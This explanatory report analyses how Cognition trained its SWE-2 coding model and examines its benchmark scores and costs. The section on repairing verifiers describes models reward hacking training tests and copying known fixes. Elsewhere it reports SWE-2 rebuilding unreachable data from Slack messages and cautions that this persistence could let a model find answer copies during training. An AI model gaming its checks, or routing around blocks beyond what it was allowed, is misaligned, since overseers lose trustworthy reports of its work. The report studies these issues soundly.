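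The length-weighted formula assumes that token gradients are at right angles, but they may not be, especially if a model repeats the same habit throughout a rollout. If they all pointed the same way, |G|² would grow with the square of the length, and the best baseline in the example would be about 0.09. Another weakness is that each rollout affects its own baseline. The 40,000-token failure supplies half the tokens in its group, which lowers the baseline from 0.5 to 0.25 and changes the failure's advantage from −0.50 to −0.25. This effect shrinks as the number of rollouts per task grows.

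Hao and colleagues found modest gains when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their method scored 68.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, against 68.0% for GRPO with its plain baseline. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 50.0% against GRPO's 50.2%, but with 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 85.3% at least once, against 81.3% for GRPO. GRPO also divides advantages by the spread of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

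They also made every update from fresh rollouts by the current model, which by itself added about 2 points on both AIME tests. Cognition's asynchronous training gives up that benefit for speed. The length-weighted baseline may help Cognition more than it helped them, because coding rollouts vary widely in length and the cost penalty links length to reward even among successful rollouts. But the baseline can't explain why SWE-2 is better than SWE-1.7, since Cognition used it for both.

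### Rollouts in four and eight bits

Producing rollouts takes up most of the time in RL for a large mixture-of-experts model, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another such model. Cognition reports that it generated SWE-2's rollouts at a throughput similar to SWE-1.7's, although the base model has almost three times as many parameters. If Cognition measured throughput per chip, this is a large improvement in its software. If it measured the whole system, extra chips could account for some of the improvement.

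Part of Cognition's answer was to use fewer bits per number, running the generators with a mixture of NVFP4 and FP8, a family of eight-bit formats. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains that NVFP4 stores four-bit numbers in blocks of 16 that share an eight-bit scale, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia's GB300 chip can do 15 quadrillion operations a second in NVFP4, 5 quadrillion in an eight-bit format and 2.5 quadrillion in the 16-bit format BF16. The chips also have to read the weights from memory for every token they generate. For a single rollout, reading Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters means moving 208 gigabytes per token in 16 bits, and would mean moving 59 gigabytes if all of them were in NVFP4.

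With four bits per weight, NVFP4 can store only 2, 3, 4 and 6 in the range from 2 to 6, each multiplied by the block's scale, so the generators round a weight of 3.2 to 3. In quantization-aware training, the trainer also calculates with 3, but it stores 3.2 and applies updates to that number. A small update, for example to 3.25, doesn't change the value the generators use. After enough updates in the same direction, the stored weight passes 3.5 and is rounded to 4 instead.

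SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's published weights as MXFP4, a slightly different format from NVFP4 that uses blocks of 32 weights instead of 16. An unusually large weight forces a coarse scale on its whole block, so it affects 31 other weights in MXFP4 but only 15 in NVFP4.

Experiments by other groups suggest that low precision is harder to manage in long rollouts by very large models. LMSYS, which develops open-source software for running models, tested a 30-billion-parameter model in *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026). Rewards rose almost identically in 16, eight and four bits, and the smaller formats saved time. *TRACE* (2026) describes a 50-step run of ordinary quantization-aware training on a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The largest gap between the generators' and trainers' log-probabilities was about 2.9, meaning their probabilities for some token differed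 by a factor of 18. The average reward fell from about 0.75 to 0.59, and entropy also fell. With the method proposed in *TRACE*, the largest gap stayed near 0.95, as it did when the generators used 16 bits.

That run also stored the model's memory of earlier text in four bits, which may have made it harder than Cognition's. Even so, quantization-aware training doesn't guarantee a stable run at this size, so Cognition's report of a smaller mismatch for SWE-2 than for SWE-1.7 is notable. A.X K2's developers were more cautious and used the same eight-bit format for generating and training.

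Faster arithmetic shortens only part of RL training. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling 2 Small with NVFP4 in the expert layers and eight bits for calculating updates. Its RL ran 20% faster than with eight bits throughout, although the chip's peak speed is three times as high in NVFP4. The company also had to reduce communication between the chips, which had become a bottleneck.

### A small model that guesses ahead

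A language model normally writes one token per pass through its layers. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single pass can produce several tokens. The software always keeps a guess if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the large model gives it 30% and the draft model gave it 60%, the software keeps it half the time. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token in a way that corrects for the draft model's errors. The finished text therefore has exactly the same probabilities as it would without the draft model, so a poor draft model slows RL down but doesn't distort what the large model learns.

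If the draft model makes four guesses and each has a chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴. At a = 80%, that is about 3.4 tokens. RL keeps changing the large model, so a draft model that isn't updated gets worse at predicting it. If acceptance fell to 60%, each pass would give about 2.3 tokens. Cognition avoided this by training the draft model "online", during the run.

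LMSYS (2026) trained a draft model that raised Kimi K3's speed from about 113 to about 423 tokens a second when handling one request at a time. The gain is usually smaller in RL, where each chip works on many rollouts at once and has less idle capacity for checking the draft model's guesses, which it may throw away.

### Keeping the chips busy

Cognition also improved the scheduling of SWE-2's rollouts. Its account of SWE-1.6 describes one way scheduling can save work. An agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so Baronio and colleagues sent all of a rollout's requests to the same group of chips, which still had the earlier text in memory. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, those chips process 100,000 tokens of input instead of the about 5 million they would process if they started afresh each time.

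Rollouts of very different lengths can also leave chips idle. In the system that LMSYS (2026) describes, a new rollout starts as soon as another finishes, so the number in progress stays steady even if one takes hours. The developer can also discard finished groups that have become too old.

The computers that run the agents' commands, by contrast, spend most of their time waiting for the model. According to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, Moonshot found that its sandboxes, the isolated computers in which Kimi K3 ran code, could spend up to 98% of their time waiting. Moonshot's software freezes a waiting sandbox, frees the processor and memory, and can restore the sandbox in as little as 49 milliseconds. Moonshot published this software under a permissive licence, so other developers can use it.

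Cognition described SWE-2's training as its first RL run on a model with multiple trillions of parameters. *Forge V2.0* (2026), published by the Chinese company MiniMax on 4 December, describes an RL system of similar scale, built for models with 3 trillion parameters, a context window of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 chips. MiniMax used it to train M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses 66 billion for each token, so it needs less than two-thirds as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3. The closest comparable chip count from Cognition is for SWE-1.6, which Baronio and colleagues trained on "thousands" of Nvidia GB200 chips.

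RL on Kimi K3 is also possible on a smaller scale. LMSYS used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The generators and trainers shared the same chips. In 12 hours, Kimi K3's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. But short mathematics problems are much easier to set up than coding tasks, because they need no sandbox and a program can check the answer.

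### More tasks, with extra instructions

Cognition tripled its number of RL environments for SWE-2. A coding environment consists of a repository, the software needed to run it, a task and a verifier. Cognition's overview of the training gives only the ratio, not the number of environments before or after the increase.

A stronger base model needs new tasks because it already solves more of the old ones on every attempt. A larger collection also lets a run continue longer before tasks repeat, which reduces the risk that the model learns particular answers instead of general skills.

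Cognition also added "instruction-following overlays", which, judging by the name, are extra instructions added to existing tasks. For the leap-year bug, one overlay might tell the model to change nothing outside the calendar module, and another might forbid new software libraries. A program can check both from the list of changed files. If breaking an instruction fails the whole rollout, a correct fix that also reformats the invoice code gets no more reward than an incorrect one.

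This kind of training would suit Kimi K3, which Moonshot warned might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. The tasks also take little extra work to create, since five overlays turn one repository and one bug into five different tasks. But overlays teach the model to obey written limits, and a different kind of verifier is needed for a maintainer's unwritten preferences.

### Using earlier checkpoints to repair the verifiers

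Pan and colleagues had already hardened SWE-1.7's tasks against reward hacking. For SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly used earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model from the same project) to help strengthen the verifiers, a process it calls a "flywheel".

With the shop's bug, such a cycle could begin when a checkpoint passes the test with a fix that works only for 2024. A reviewer or another model detects this and adds 2028 to the test. The same fix now earns 0 instead of 1, so the next checkpoint has to fix the function or find another flaw in the test. Each round tests the verifier against a model that has learnt from the previous repairs.

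Finding flaws early matters because RL reinforces any trick that works. If a trick works on many tasks but appears in only one rollout in 1,000, someone who reads 200 rollouts has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A training system that uses 1,200 rollouts per update will reward it in about 70% of updates. Earlier checkpoints are useful for finding flaws because they tend to find the same shortcuts as the model in training, including some that a human author wouldn't think to try.

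They are less useful for finding tricks that only a more capable model can manage. Cognition observed that SWE-2 had become more willing to try another route when the obvious one was blocked. In one case, it couldn't connect to a data source, so it reconstructed the data from Slack messages it was already allowed to read. A user would be glad of that, but in a training task the same persistence could lead a model to find a copy of the answer.

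A stricter test doesn't catch copying, because the copied fix is correct. Jain and colleagues at Cursor found the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro by using an agent to read the records of what the model had done. A verifier that checks only the finished code would have passed them all. Reading the records has limits too, especially if the reviewing model had the same training as the model it reviews. If both accept a weak test of the leap-year fix, neither will report a problem.

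Repairs can also make a verifier too strict. If it rejects valid fixes, training discourages good work, so each repaired verifier must also be checked against valid solutions, as in FrontierCode's quality control.

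## SWE-2's benchmark scores at launch (September 2026)

On the day of the release, Cognition published SWE-2's results on four tests, next to those of Kimi K3, SWE-1.7 and four models from rival companies:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
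| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 came first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, second on DeepSWE, third on FrontierCode and fourth on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's claim that it matches Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol covers only FrontierCode and DeepSWE.

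The company Datacurve runs DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks on 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the verifiers by hand to check what the finished program does, so a solution can differ from the expected one and still pass. Agents attempt each task four times without internet access.

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can write and debug code, set up software and recover from failures in a terminal. Stanford and the Laude Institute led its first release in 2025, and Laude now hosts it with Harbor, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The two versions in Cognition's table are very different tests. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks and updates a set from November 2025 with fixes to 28 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Version 4 has 66 tasks from a new, much harder set that first appeared in July 2026.

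### Harnesses and effort levels

Each FrontierCode score is from the effort level at which the model scored best. LLM Reference, which copied the settings from Cognition's data file on 5 October, lists SWE-2 at max effort in Devin, Fable 5.1 at medium in Claude Code (Anthropic's harness), GPT-6 Astra at max in Codex, and Grok 4.6 at high in Grok Build. It lists Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness from Princeton, with no effort level. LLM Reference's scores match those in the launch table, so the settings probably do too.

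The difference between SWE-2's and Kimi K3's FrontierCode scores may therefore reflect the change of harness as well as Cognition's training. Changing the harness can change a score by several points. On the official leaderboard for the older test, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-5.5 scores 83.2% in Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2, a harness from Terminal-Bench's developers. Fable 5 scores 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2.

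Kimi K3 has scored higher than the 88.3% in Cognition's table. Backboard's *We Scored 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 With Kimi* reports that Kimi K3 solved 81 of the 89 tasks (91.0%, 1.8 points below SWE-2) in Backboard's own harness, with DeepSeek V4 Flash doing some of the smaller jobs. Backboard was advertising its harness, and it admits that Kimi K3's results vary a lot from run to run. Even so, a better harness might account for part of SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3.

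Cognition doesn't seem to have picked low scores for Kimi K3 to compare SWE-2 against. The 88.3% it reports for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the same as Moonshot AI's own result, obtained at max effort in its Kimi Code harness. The 68.5% it reports on DeepSWE is one point higher than Moonshot's 67.5% and matches Together AI's result from 452 attempts at max effort. With Moonshot's figure, SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3 on DeepSWE would have been 5.5 points instead of 4.5.

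Cognition's figures for rival models also look fair. On Terminal-Bench 4, its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 match Snorkel AI's leaderboard exactly. Its score for Fable 5.1 is about two points lower (55.8% against 57.9%), which is within the leaderboard's margin of error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Cognition gives Fable 5.1 91.4%, which is 6.4 points higher than the 85.0% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), where the model ran in Terminus 2.

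### How much a 0.9-point gap means

SWE-2 scored within one point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, but chance could easily have moved either score by more than that. Luck on individual attempts gives each score a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The choice of tasks adds more error, because a different 100 tasks of the same kind might suit one model better. Repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce this second error.

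The DeepSWE results that Together AI compared give a rough idea of how much each source contributes to the variance. Kimi K3 failed 31.5% of its attempts. If every task were equally hard, two attempts at the same task would both fail 9.9% of the time (0.315²). They actually both failed 18.0% of the time, because some tasks were much harder than others. The difference, 0.081, is the variance that comes from the tasks. The variance of a single attempt is 0.216 (0.315 × 0.685), so the tasks account for about 37% of it. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives 51%.

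Suppose that on FrontierCode half the variance comes from the tasks and half from luck on each attempt. Suppose also that every attempt scores either 0 or 1, which is nearly true because passing solutions usually earn most of the points. At a score of 50%, the variance of one attempt is 0.25, so each half is 0.125. Five attempts per task divide the luck by five:

standard error = √((0.125 + 0.125/5) / 100) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

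The two models did the same 100 tasks, which allows a paired comparison: the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and averages the differences. An unusual number of hard tasks in Main would lower both scores but hardly change the gap between them. If each model had done a different set of 100 tasks, the gap would have a standard error of 3.9 × √2, or 5.5 points.

Pairing helps only if the same tasks are hard for both models. A correlation of 1 would mean that difficulty varied across tasks in exactly the same way for both models, and 0 would mean that a task's difficulty for one model was unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

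| Comparison | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Different tasks, or same tasks with correlation 0 | 5.5 points |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.8 | 3.2 points |
| Same tasks, correlation 1 | 2.2 points |

The 0.9-point gap is less than half the smallest of these errors. If Fable 5.1 really were 0.9 points better on these 100 tasks, SWE-2 would still come out ahead in about one rerun in three. With a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point lead for Fable 5.1 to a 5-point lead for SWE-2. With the same correlation, a benchmark would need nearly 10,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.9 points.

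SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 were fairly close on FrontierCode at launch, but the result can't show which was better, or that they were equal. The same is true of SWE-2's 2-point lead over Grok 4.6 and its 3.3-point deficit to GPT-6 Astra. On DeepSWE, whose tasks Cognition didn't write, SWE-2 scored 5.6 points more than Fable 5.1, which is about two standard errors in a paired comparison under similar assumptions. This is better evidence than the FrontierCode result that SWE-2 can keep up with Fable 5.1 on work in existing code projects.

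An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. In four attempts at each DeepSWE task, Kimi K3 solved slightly more tasks at least once than Fable 5 did (89.4% against 88.5%), but Fable 5 solved 58 tasks all four times and Kimi K3 only 45. A programmer who runs an agent once and relies on the result would prefer Fable 5's consistency. Cognition's table can't show whether its training made SWE-2 more consistent than Kimi K3.

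### Why SWE-2 fell so far behind on Terminal-Bench 4

On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Every percentage in the table's Terminal-Bench 4 column matches a whole number of successes out of 330, which suggests that each model attempted each of the 66 tasks five times. SWE-2 would then have had 90 successes and Fable 5.1 would have had 184. Under the same half-and-half assumption, the 28.5-point gap is more than four standard errors, even without pairing, so luck can't explain it.

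On version 2.1, by contrast, SWE-2 was 1.4 points ahead, or roughly one task out of 89. All the models in the table except SWE-1.7 scored between 88% and 93%. Snorkel AI notes that every task in version 2.1 has been solved by some agent, and Terminal-Bench cited the number of tasks that had become too easy as a reason for building a harder test. When models pass nearly every task, a large difference in ability may produce only a small difference in score.

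That crowding near the top isn't enough to explain the reversal. On version 4, Fable 5.1 had about 1.26 successes for every failure and SWE-2 had 0.38, so Fable 5.1's odds of success were 3.4 times as high. If Fable 5.1 had the same advantage on version 2.1, where it scored 91.4%, SWE-2 would have scored about 76%. It actually scored 92.8%. Either the two versions test different skills, or something raised SWE-2's score on the older one.

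The skills do differ. Terminal-Bench drew its new tasks from seven domains to cover a wider range of work. One of these tasks, gsea-proteomics, involves analyzing proteins, and Cognition used it to demonstrate the speed of SWE-2 Flash. An agent trained mostly to repair and extend software may lack the knowledge for such a task, or may not notice when its answer is scientifically wrong. The tasks can also take hundreds of steps, and one early mistake can ruin the result. Terminal-Bench allows eight hours for each task in version 4 and found that leading models rarely run out of time.

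Cognition's later work fits this explanation. Cognition added training on science, cybersecurity and much longer jobs for SWE-2.1, which scored about twice as high as SWE-2 on the next version of Terminal-Bench. Both models started from Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's size or design can't have held SWE-2 back.

Familiarity with the older tasks may also have contributed. They had been public since November 2025, so developers had time to train models on similar ones, and the training data might also have included their solutions. Cognition's results don't show that this happened with SWE-2. Early access to the newer tasks can't explain Anthropic's lead, because Fable 5 scored 44.5% on version 4 despite coming out in June, a month before those tasks were published.

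SWE-2's weakness on Terminal-Bench 4 came mostly from its base model, Kimi K3, which scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's training added 5.8 points on both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4, which closed 87% of the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and 17% of the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.

Not all open models share SWE-2's weakness on Terminal-Bench 4. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40.1% on FrontierCode, almost 10 points less than SWE-2, but 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, over 14 points more. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 91.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly behind SWE-2, and 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, 15 points ahead. SWE-2's first place on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have misled a customer choosing a model for varied terminal work.

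### What Cognition added to Kimi K3

On the four tests in the launch table, SWE-2 scored between 4.5 and 5.8 points more than Kimi K3. The last column gives each gain as a share of the distance from Kimi K3's score to 100%:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 points | 10% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 points | 14% |
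| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 points | 7% |

On FrontierCode, SWE-1.7 had gained 12.2 points over its own starting model, more than twice SWE-2's gain. One explanation is that a stronger starting model leaves less room to improve. This fits Terminal-Bench 2.1, where SWE-2 gained only 4.5 points to SWE-1.7's 8.8 but gained a larger share of the points its starting model had missed (38% against 32%). It fits FrontierCode less well, because that share fell from 17% for SWE-1.7 to 10% for SWE-2. Kimi K3 still failed or lost points on more than half of that test, so SWE-2 had plenty of room to improve.

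Moonshot may instead have already taught Kimi K3 the habits that were easiest to improve. The cost penalty is another possible reason. Cognition trained SWE-2 to save money as well as to solve more tasks, so part of its improvement may have gone into cheaper attempts rather than higher scores. The launch results can't separate these explanations, and the change of harness on FrontierCode makes separating them even harder.

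SWE-2's four gains over Kimi K3 are similar, but each has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so the true gains from Cognition's training could differ much more than the measured ones. Similar gains in points can also be very different relative to Kimi K3's score. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 gained 5.8 points and solved 27% more tasks than Kimi K3 did, while on version 2.1 it gained 4.5 points and solved only 5% more.

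The gain averaged 5.2 points over the four tests, with a standard error of about 1.5. It is very unlikely to be luck, although some of it may come from the harness. The gain was no larger on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode, than on Terminal-Bench 4, an outside test. This makes it less likely that Cognition simply trained SWE-2 to suit FrontierCode.

That suspicion was more justified for SWE-1.7, which did much worse on DeepSWE than its FrontierCode score suggested. SWE-2 scored 35.3 points higher than SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE, and its new starting model, Kimi K3, accounted for all but 4.5 of those points.

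### No outside score for SWE-2

By early December 2026, nobody outside Cognition appears to have published a test of SWE-2. The FrontierCode scores that Epoch AI and LLM Reference display come from Cognition. Neither SWE-2 nor Kimi K3 is among the 23 entries on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard. Cognition offered SWE-2 only inside its own products at launch, which makes it hard to test in the same harness as other models, though an outsider could run Devin CLI on a public benchmark.

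An independent test would be useful even if Cognition reports its results honestly, because small changes in method can greatly affect scores. On 4 November, Cognition reported a score of 56.3% for SWE-2 on SWE-Atlas QA, a question-and-answer test. Twenty days later, in its post on SWE-2.1, Cognition reported 63.7% for the same model. The 7.4-point difference is larger than any of SWE-2's gains over Kimi K3 in the launch table.

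The closest outside check on these scores is a test of Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 is built on. Kotlin (2026), the programming language project, publishes a leaderboard of coding agents. In its 20 November update, Fable 5.1 solved 73.7% of the tasks in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 solved 66.7% in the OpenCode harness. That 7.0-point gap is close to the 6.7-point gap between the two models on Cognition's FrontierCode, so FrontierCode seems to have placed Kimi K3 about right. If SWE-2 scored 5 or 6 points above Kimi K3 on Kotlin's leaderboard, it would almost match Fable 5.1, as it does on FrontierCode, but none of the ten highest entries uses SWE-2.

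## What SWE-2 costs to run, and how it works through a task (September 2026)

At launch, Cognition reported that SWE-2 cost 64% less than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 Main and scored 0.9 points lower. It also reported that SWE-2 came within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and DeepSWE at a quarter of the cost. By these figures, FrontierCode work that cost $1 with Fable 5.1 cost $0.36 with SWE-2, and would cost about $1.44 with GPT-6 Astra if the one-quarter ratio holds for FrontierCode alone.

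According to LLM Reference, Cognition's comparison with Fable 5.1 uses scores from SWE-2 at max effort and Fable 5.1 at medium effort.

Some reports of the launch gave the saving as "up to 70%", which matches neither of Cognition's figures. It probably comes from the list prices of Kimi K3 and Fable 5, the version before Fable 5.1. Fortune (2026) reported that a million output tokens cost $15 with Kimi K3 and $50 with Fable, a difference of 70%. Dubach, in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, also arrived at roughly 70% when he applied Anthropic's prices to the record of a session he had run with Kimi K3. SWE-2 has the same list prices as Kimi K3, so the figure is right for SWE-2 too, but only as a comparison of prices per token with Fable 5, because it doesn't account for how many tokens each model uses.

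SWE-2 probably cost over 70% less per task than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 had lower prices for cached (recently stored) input than Fable 5. On FrontierCode's larger Extended set, Cognition measured a cost per task of $5.84 for Fable 5 and $2.68 for Fable 5.1, both at medium effort. If the ratio between the two was similar on Main, SWE-2 cost about 17% as much as Fable 5 there.

Kimi K3 was already cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 before Cognition trained it. In Together AI's *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE* (2026), a rollout cost $4.65 with Kimi K3, about 35% of the $13.41 it cost with Fable 5. Together, the two estimates suggest that Cognition's training and harness roughly halved the cost of using Kimi K3, but they come from different benchmarks, so the true factor could be quite different.

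### Where the money goes

Cognition calculates the cost per rollout on FrontierCode 2.0 from list prices, and presumably did the same for version 1.1. The cost covers cached input (mostly the earlier conversation, resent at every step), new input (such as a file the agent has just opened) and output, which includes the model's thinking.

Dubach's session shows how they add up. It took 115 requests to Kimi K3, and the bill came to $7.18. Moonshot's list prices reproduce it to within a cent:

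| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 12.95 million | $0.30 | $3.89 | 54% |
| New input | 0.69 million | $3.00 | $2.07 | 29% |
| Output | 0.08 million | $15.00 | $1.23 | 17% |

The average request contained about 119,000 input tokens and produced about 700 output tokens. Cached input was the cheapest kind of token, but there was so much of it that it made up more than half the bill. When an agent reads a long file early in a job, the file is billed again, at the cached price, at every later step. Reading less or finishing in fewer steps can therefore save money, even if the agent writes just as much.

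### What Devin users pay

In Devin's documentation, Cognition lists SWE-2 at $3.00 per million tokens of new input, $15.00 for output and $0.30 for cached input. Moonshot charges the same for Kimi K3.

Few early users pay the list price. SWE-2 is free in Devin Desktop and Devin CLI until 30 November for customers on self-serve plans, which people buy online without negotiating a contract. In December they pay a sixth of the list price, and from January the full price. A job that used as many tokens as Dubach's session would cost nothing in November, $1.20 in December and $7.18 in January. The offer doesn't cover Devin's cloud sessions, but Teams plan members can run two at a time in a separate free mode.

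Subscriptions further weaken the link between list price and what a customer pays. Cognition gives each plan a daily and weekly allowance, which expensive models use up faster and free models don't count against. Customers on paid plans who run out can buy extra usage at list prices. For subscribers who stay within the allowance, a cheaper model allows more work per week but doesn't change the monthly bill.

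Cognition also has unusual control over the 64% saving, because it sets one of the two prices. The later SWE-2.1 was built on the same Kimi K3, but its list prices are a third lower. At those prices, SWE-2 would have saved 76% over Fable 5.1 for the same work. However, Cognition doesn't seem to have set an artificially low price for the comparison. SWE-2's price matches what Moonshot charges for a model of the same size, and other companies hosting Kimi K3 charged about as much or more.

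In November, Devin's documentation listed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The cached price is lower than SWE-2's. At those rates, Dubach's traffic would cost between $11 and $13, depending on whether Anthropic's higher charge for storing new input applies. SWE-2 would therefore cost about 40% less than Fable 5.2 on identical traffic, compared with 70% less than Fable 5.

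### Other ways to compare the cost

In its note on agents' scores and spending, METR also lists simpler comparisons, such as which of two agents scores higher for the same spending, or which spends less to reach the same score. Cognition's 64% is close to the second comparison, since 50.0% and 50.9% are nearly the same score.

But the 64% saving compares SWE-2 with Fable 5.1's best result, and a cheaper setting might have come close to that result. Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort and gained nothing from more, so its score had already levelled off by then. If, for example, it scored 49% at low effort for 60% of the medium-effort cost, a customer content with 49% would save only 40% by switching to SWE-2.

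Cognition's Devin Fusion is another alternative. On the Extended set, Fusion scored 63.2% at $1.43 per task, while Fable 5.1 alone scored 63.6% at $2.68. If SWE-2's 64% saving also held on Extended, SWE-2 would cost about a third less than Fusion.

METR argues that the spending should ideally include all costs, not just the charge for the model. It cites GDPval, a test of AI on professional work, which also counted the time experts spend reviewing and redoing the output. Review matters for coding agents because somebody has to read a failed change before rejecting it. In ordinary use, maintainers merged 70.4% of Devin's public pull requests, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub. That figure combines all the models Devin used.

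Suppose a programmer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each attempt, which adds $15. The table below uses Fable 5.1's $2.68 from the Extended set, takes 64% off for SWE-2 and treats benchmark scores as success rates:

| Cost | Fable 5.1 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model use per attempt | $2.68 | $0.96 |
| Model use and review per attempt | $17.68 | $15.96 |
| Per success at the FrontierCode scores | $34.73 | $31.92 |
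| Per success at the Terminal-Bench 4 scores | $31.68 | $58.46 |

Including the cost of review cuts SWE-2's saving on FrontierCode from 64% to 8%. The saving would disappear if SWE-2's true success rate were 5 points below Fable 5.1's, which is possible given the measured scores. On work like Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 succeeds half as often as Fable 5.1, it would cost 85% more per success. The saving is most useful to teams that can check changes automatically, or that run many small jobs on which both models nearly always succeed.

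### Fewer steps, and cheaper ones

SWE-2 also costs less than its predecessor. To compare how the two work, Cognition ran each model three times on each of FrontierCode's 100 Main tasks, 300 rollouts per effort level, and counted the steps:

| Model | Average steps | Change from SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 | |
| SWE-2 medium | 53 | −58% |
| SWE-2 high | 80 | −37% |
| SWE-2 max | 98 | −23% |

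Even at medium, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less on average. Its median rollout made its first real edit at step 18, compared with step 48 for SWE-1.7. This suggests that Cognition addressed users' complaint that SWE-1.7 explored too much, although they had complained about simple jobs and the FrontierCode tasks are much harder.

Cognition says the largest gains in efficiency came from more focused exploration, because SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of a project matter. But medium saved more steps after the first edit (about 44) than before it (about 30), according to a rough estimate that subtracts medians from averages. Some of the later saving may be exploration, since agents keep reading files after they start to edit. The rest would come from writing, building and testing in fewer steps. The cost penalty in training encouraged savings of every kind.

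SWE-2 Medium took 42% as many steps as SWE-1.7 and cost 19% as much, so its cost per step was about 45% of SWE-1.7's. One reason is that a shorter rollout has less history to resend at each step.

Suppose a conversation starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 more, 200 of them written by the model. At step 10 the harness resends about 19,000 tokens, and at step 100 about 109,000. At SWE-2's list prices, a rollout of 127 steps costs $3.53 and one of 53 steps costs $0.90. The average step is 39% cheaper in the shorter rollout (1.7 cents instead of 2.8), although the agent does the same amount at each step. The observed fall was 55%, so SWE-2 must also have read or written less per step, unless the difference between the two models' prices explains the rest.

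SWE-2's higher prices make the fall harder to explain. Maxim AI's *swe-1.7 Cost Calculator* lists $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a sixth of SWE-2's list prices. Its *swe-1.7-lightning Cost Calculator* lists $2.50 and $12.50 for what appears to be the same model at higher speed. Cognition probably used the higher-speed version's prices in its comparison, since Pan and colleagues launched SWE-1.7 on fast Cerebras chips. At the lower prices, the example's 127 steps with SWE-1.7 would have cost only $0.59, less than the 53 steps with SWE-2.

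If so, the 81% saving depends heavily on which version of SWE-1.7 a customer was using. The slower version costs a fifth as much as the faster one, so SWE-2 medium would be only about 5% cheaper than the slower version. The drop in the number of steps doesn't depend on prices, so it is better evidence that SWE-2 works more efficiently.

The newsletter Rentier Digital put SWE-1.7's cost at $1.97 per completed task. If that figure is the average cost of a rollout on FrontierCode, SWE-2 medium cost about $0.37 per rollout.

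### Finding a way around obstacles

Cognition's staff also noticed changes in behaviour when they used SWE-2. It was better at writing end-to-end tests. When a user challenged one of its conclusions, it worked through the evidence again instead of repeating the answer, and it checked users' theories before agreeing with them. It also ran programs to see what they did instead of relying on written descriptions.

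Cognition calls SWE-2 "a model whose conclusions you can trust", but it gives no counts for any of these habits. FrontierCode can't be used to confirm most of them, because nobody challenges the agent during a rollout. A fair test could give the model both true and false theories about a bug and count how often it accepts each.

In the most striking example, SWE-2 rebuilt missing data from Slack messages. Cognition describes this as resourcefulness "within the user's boundaries".

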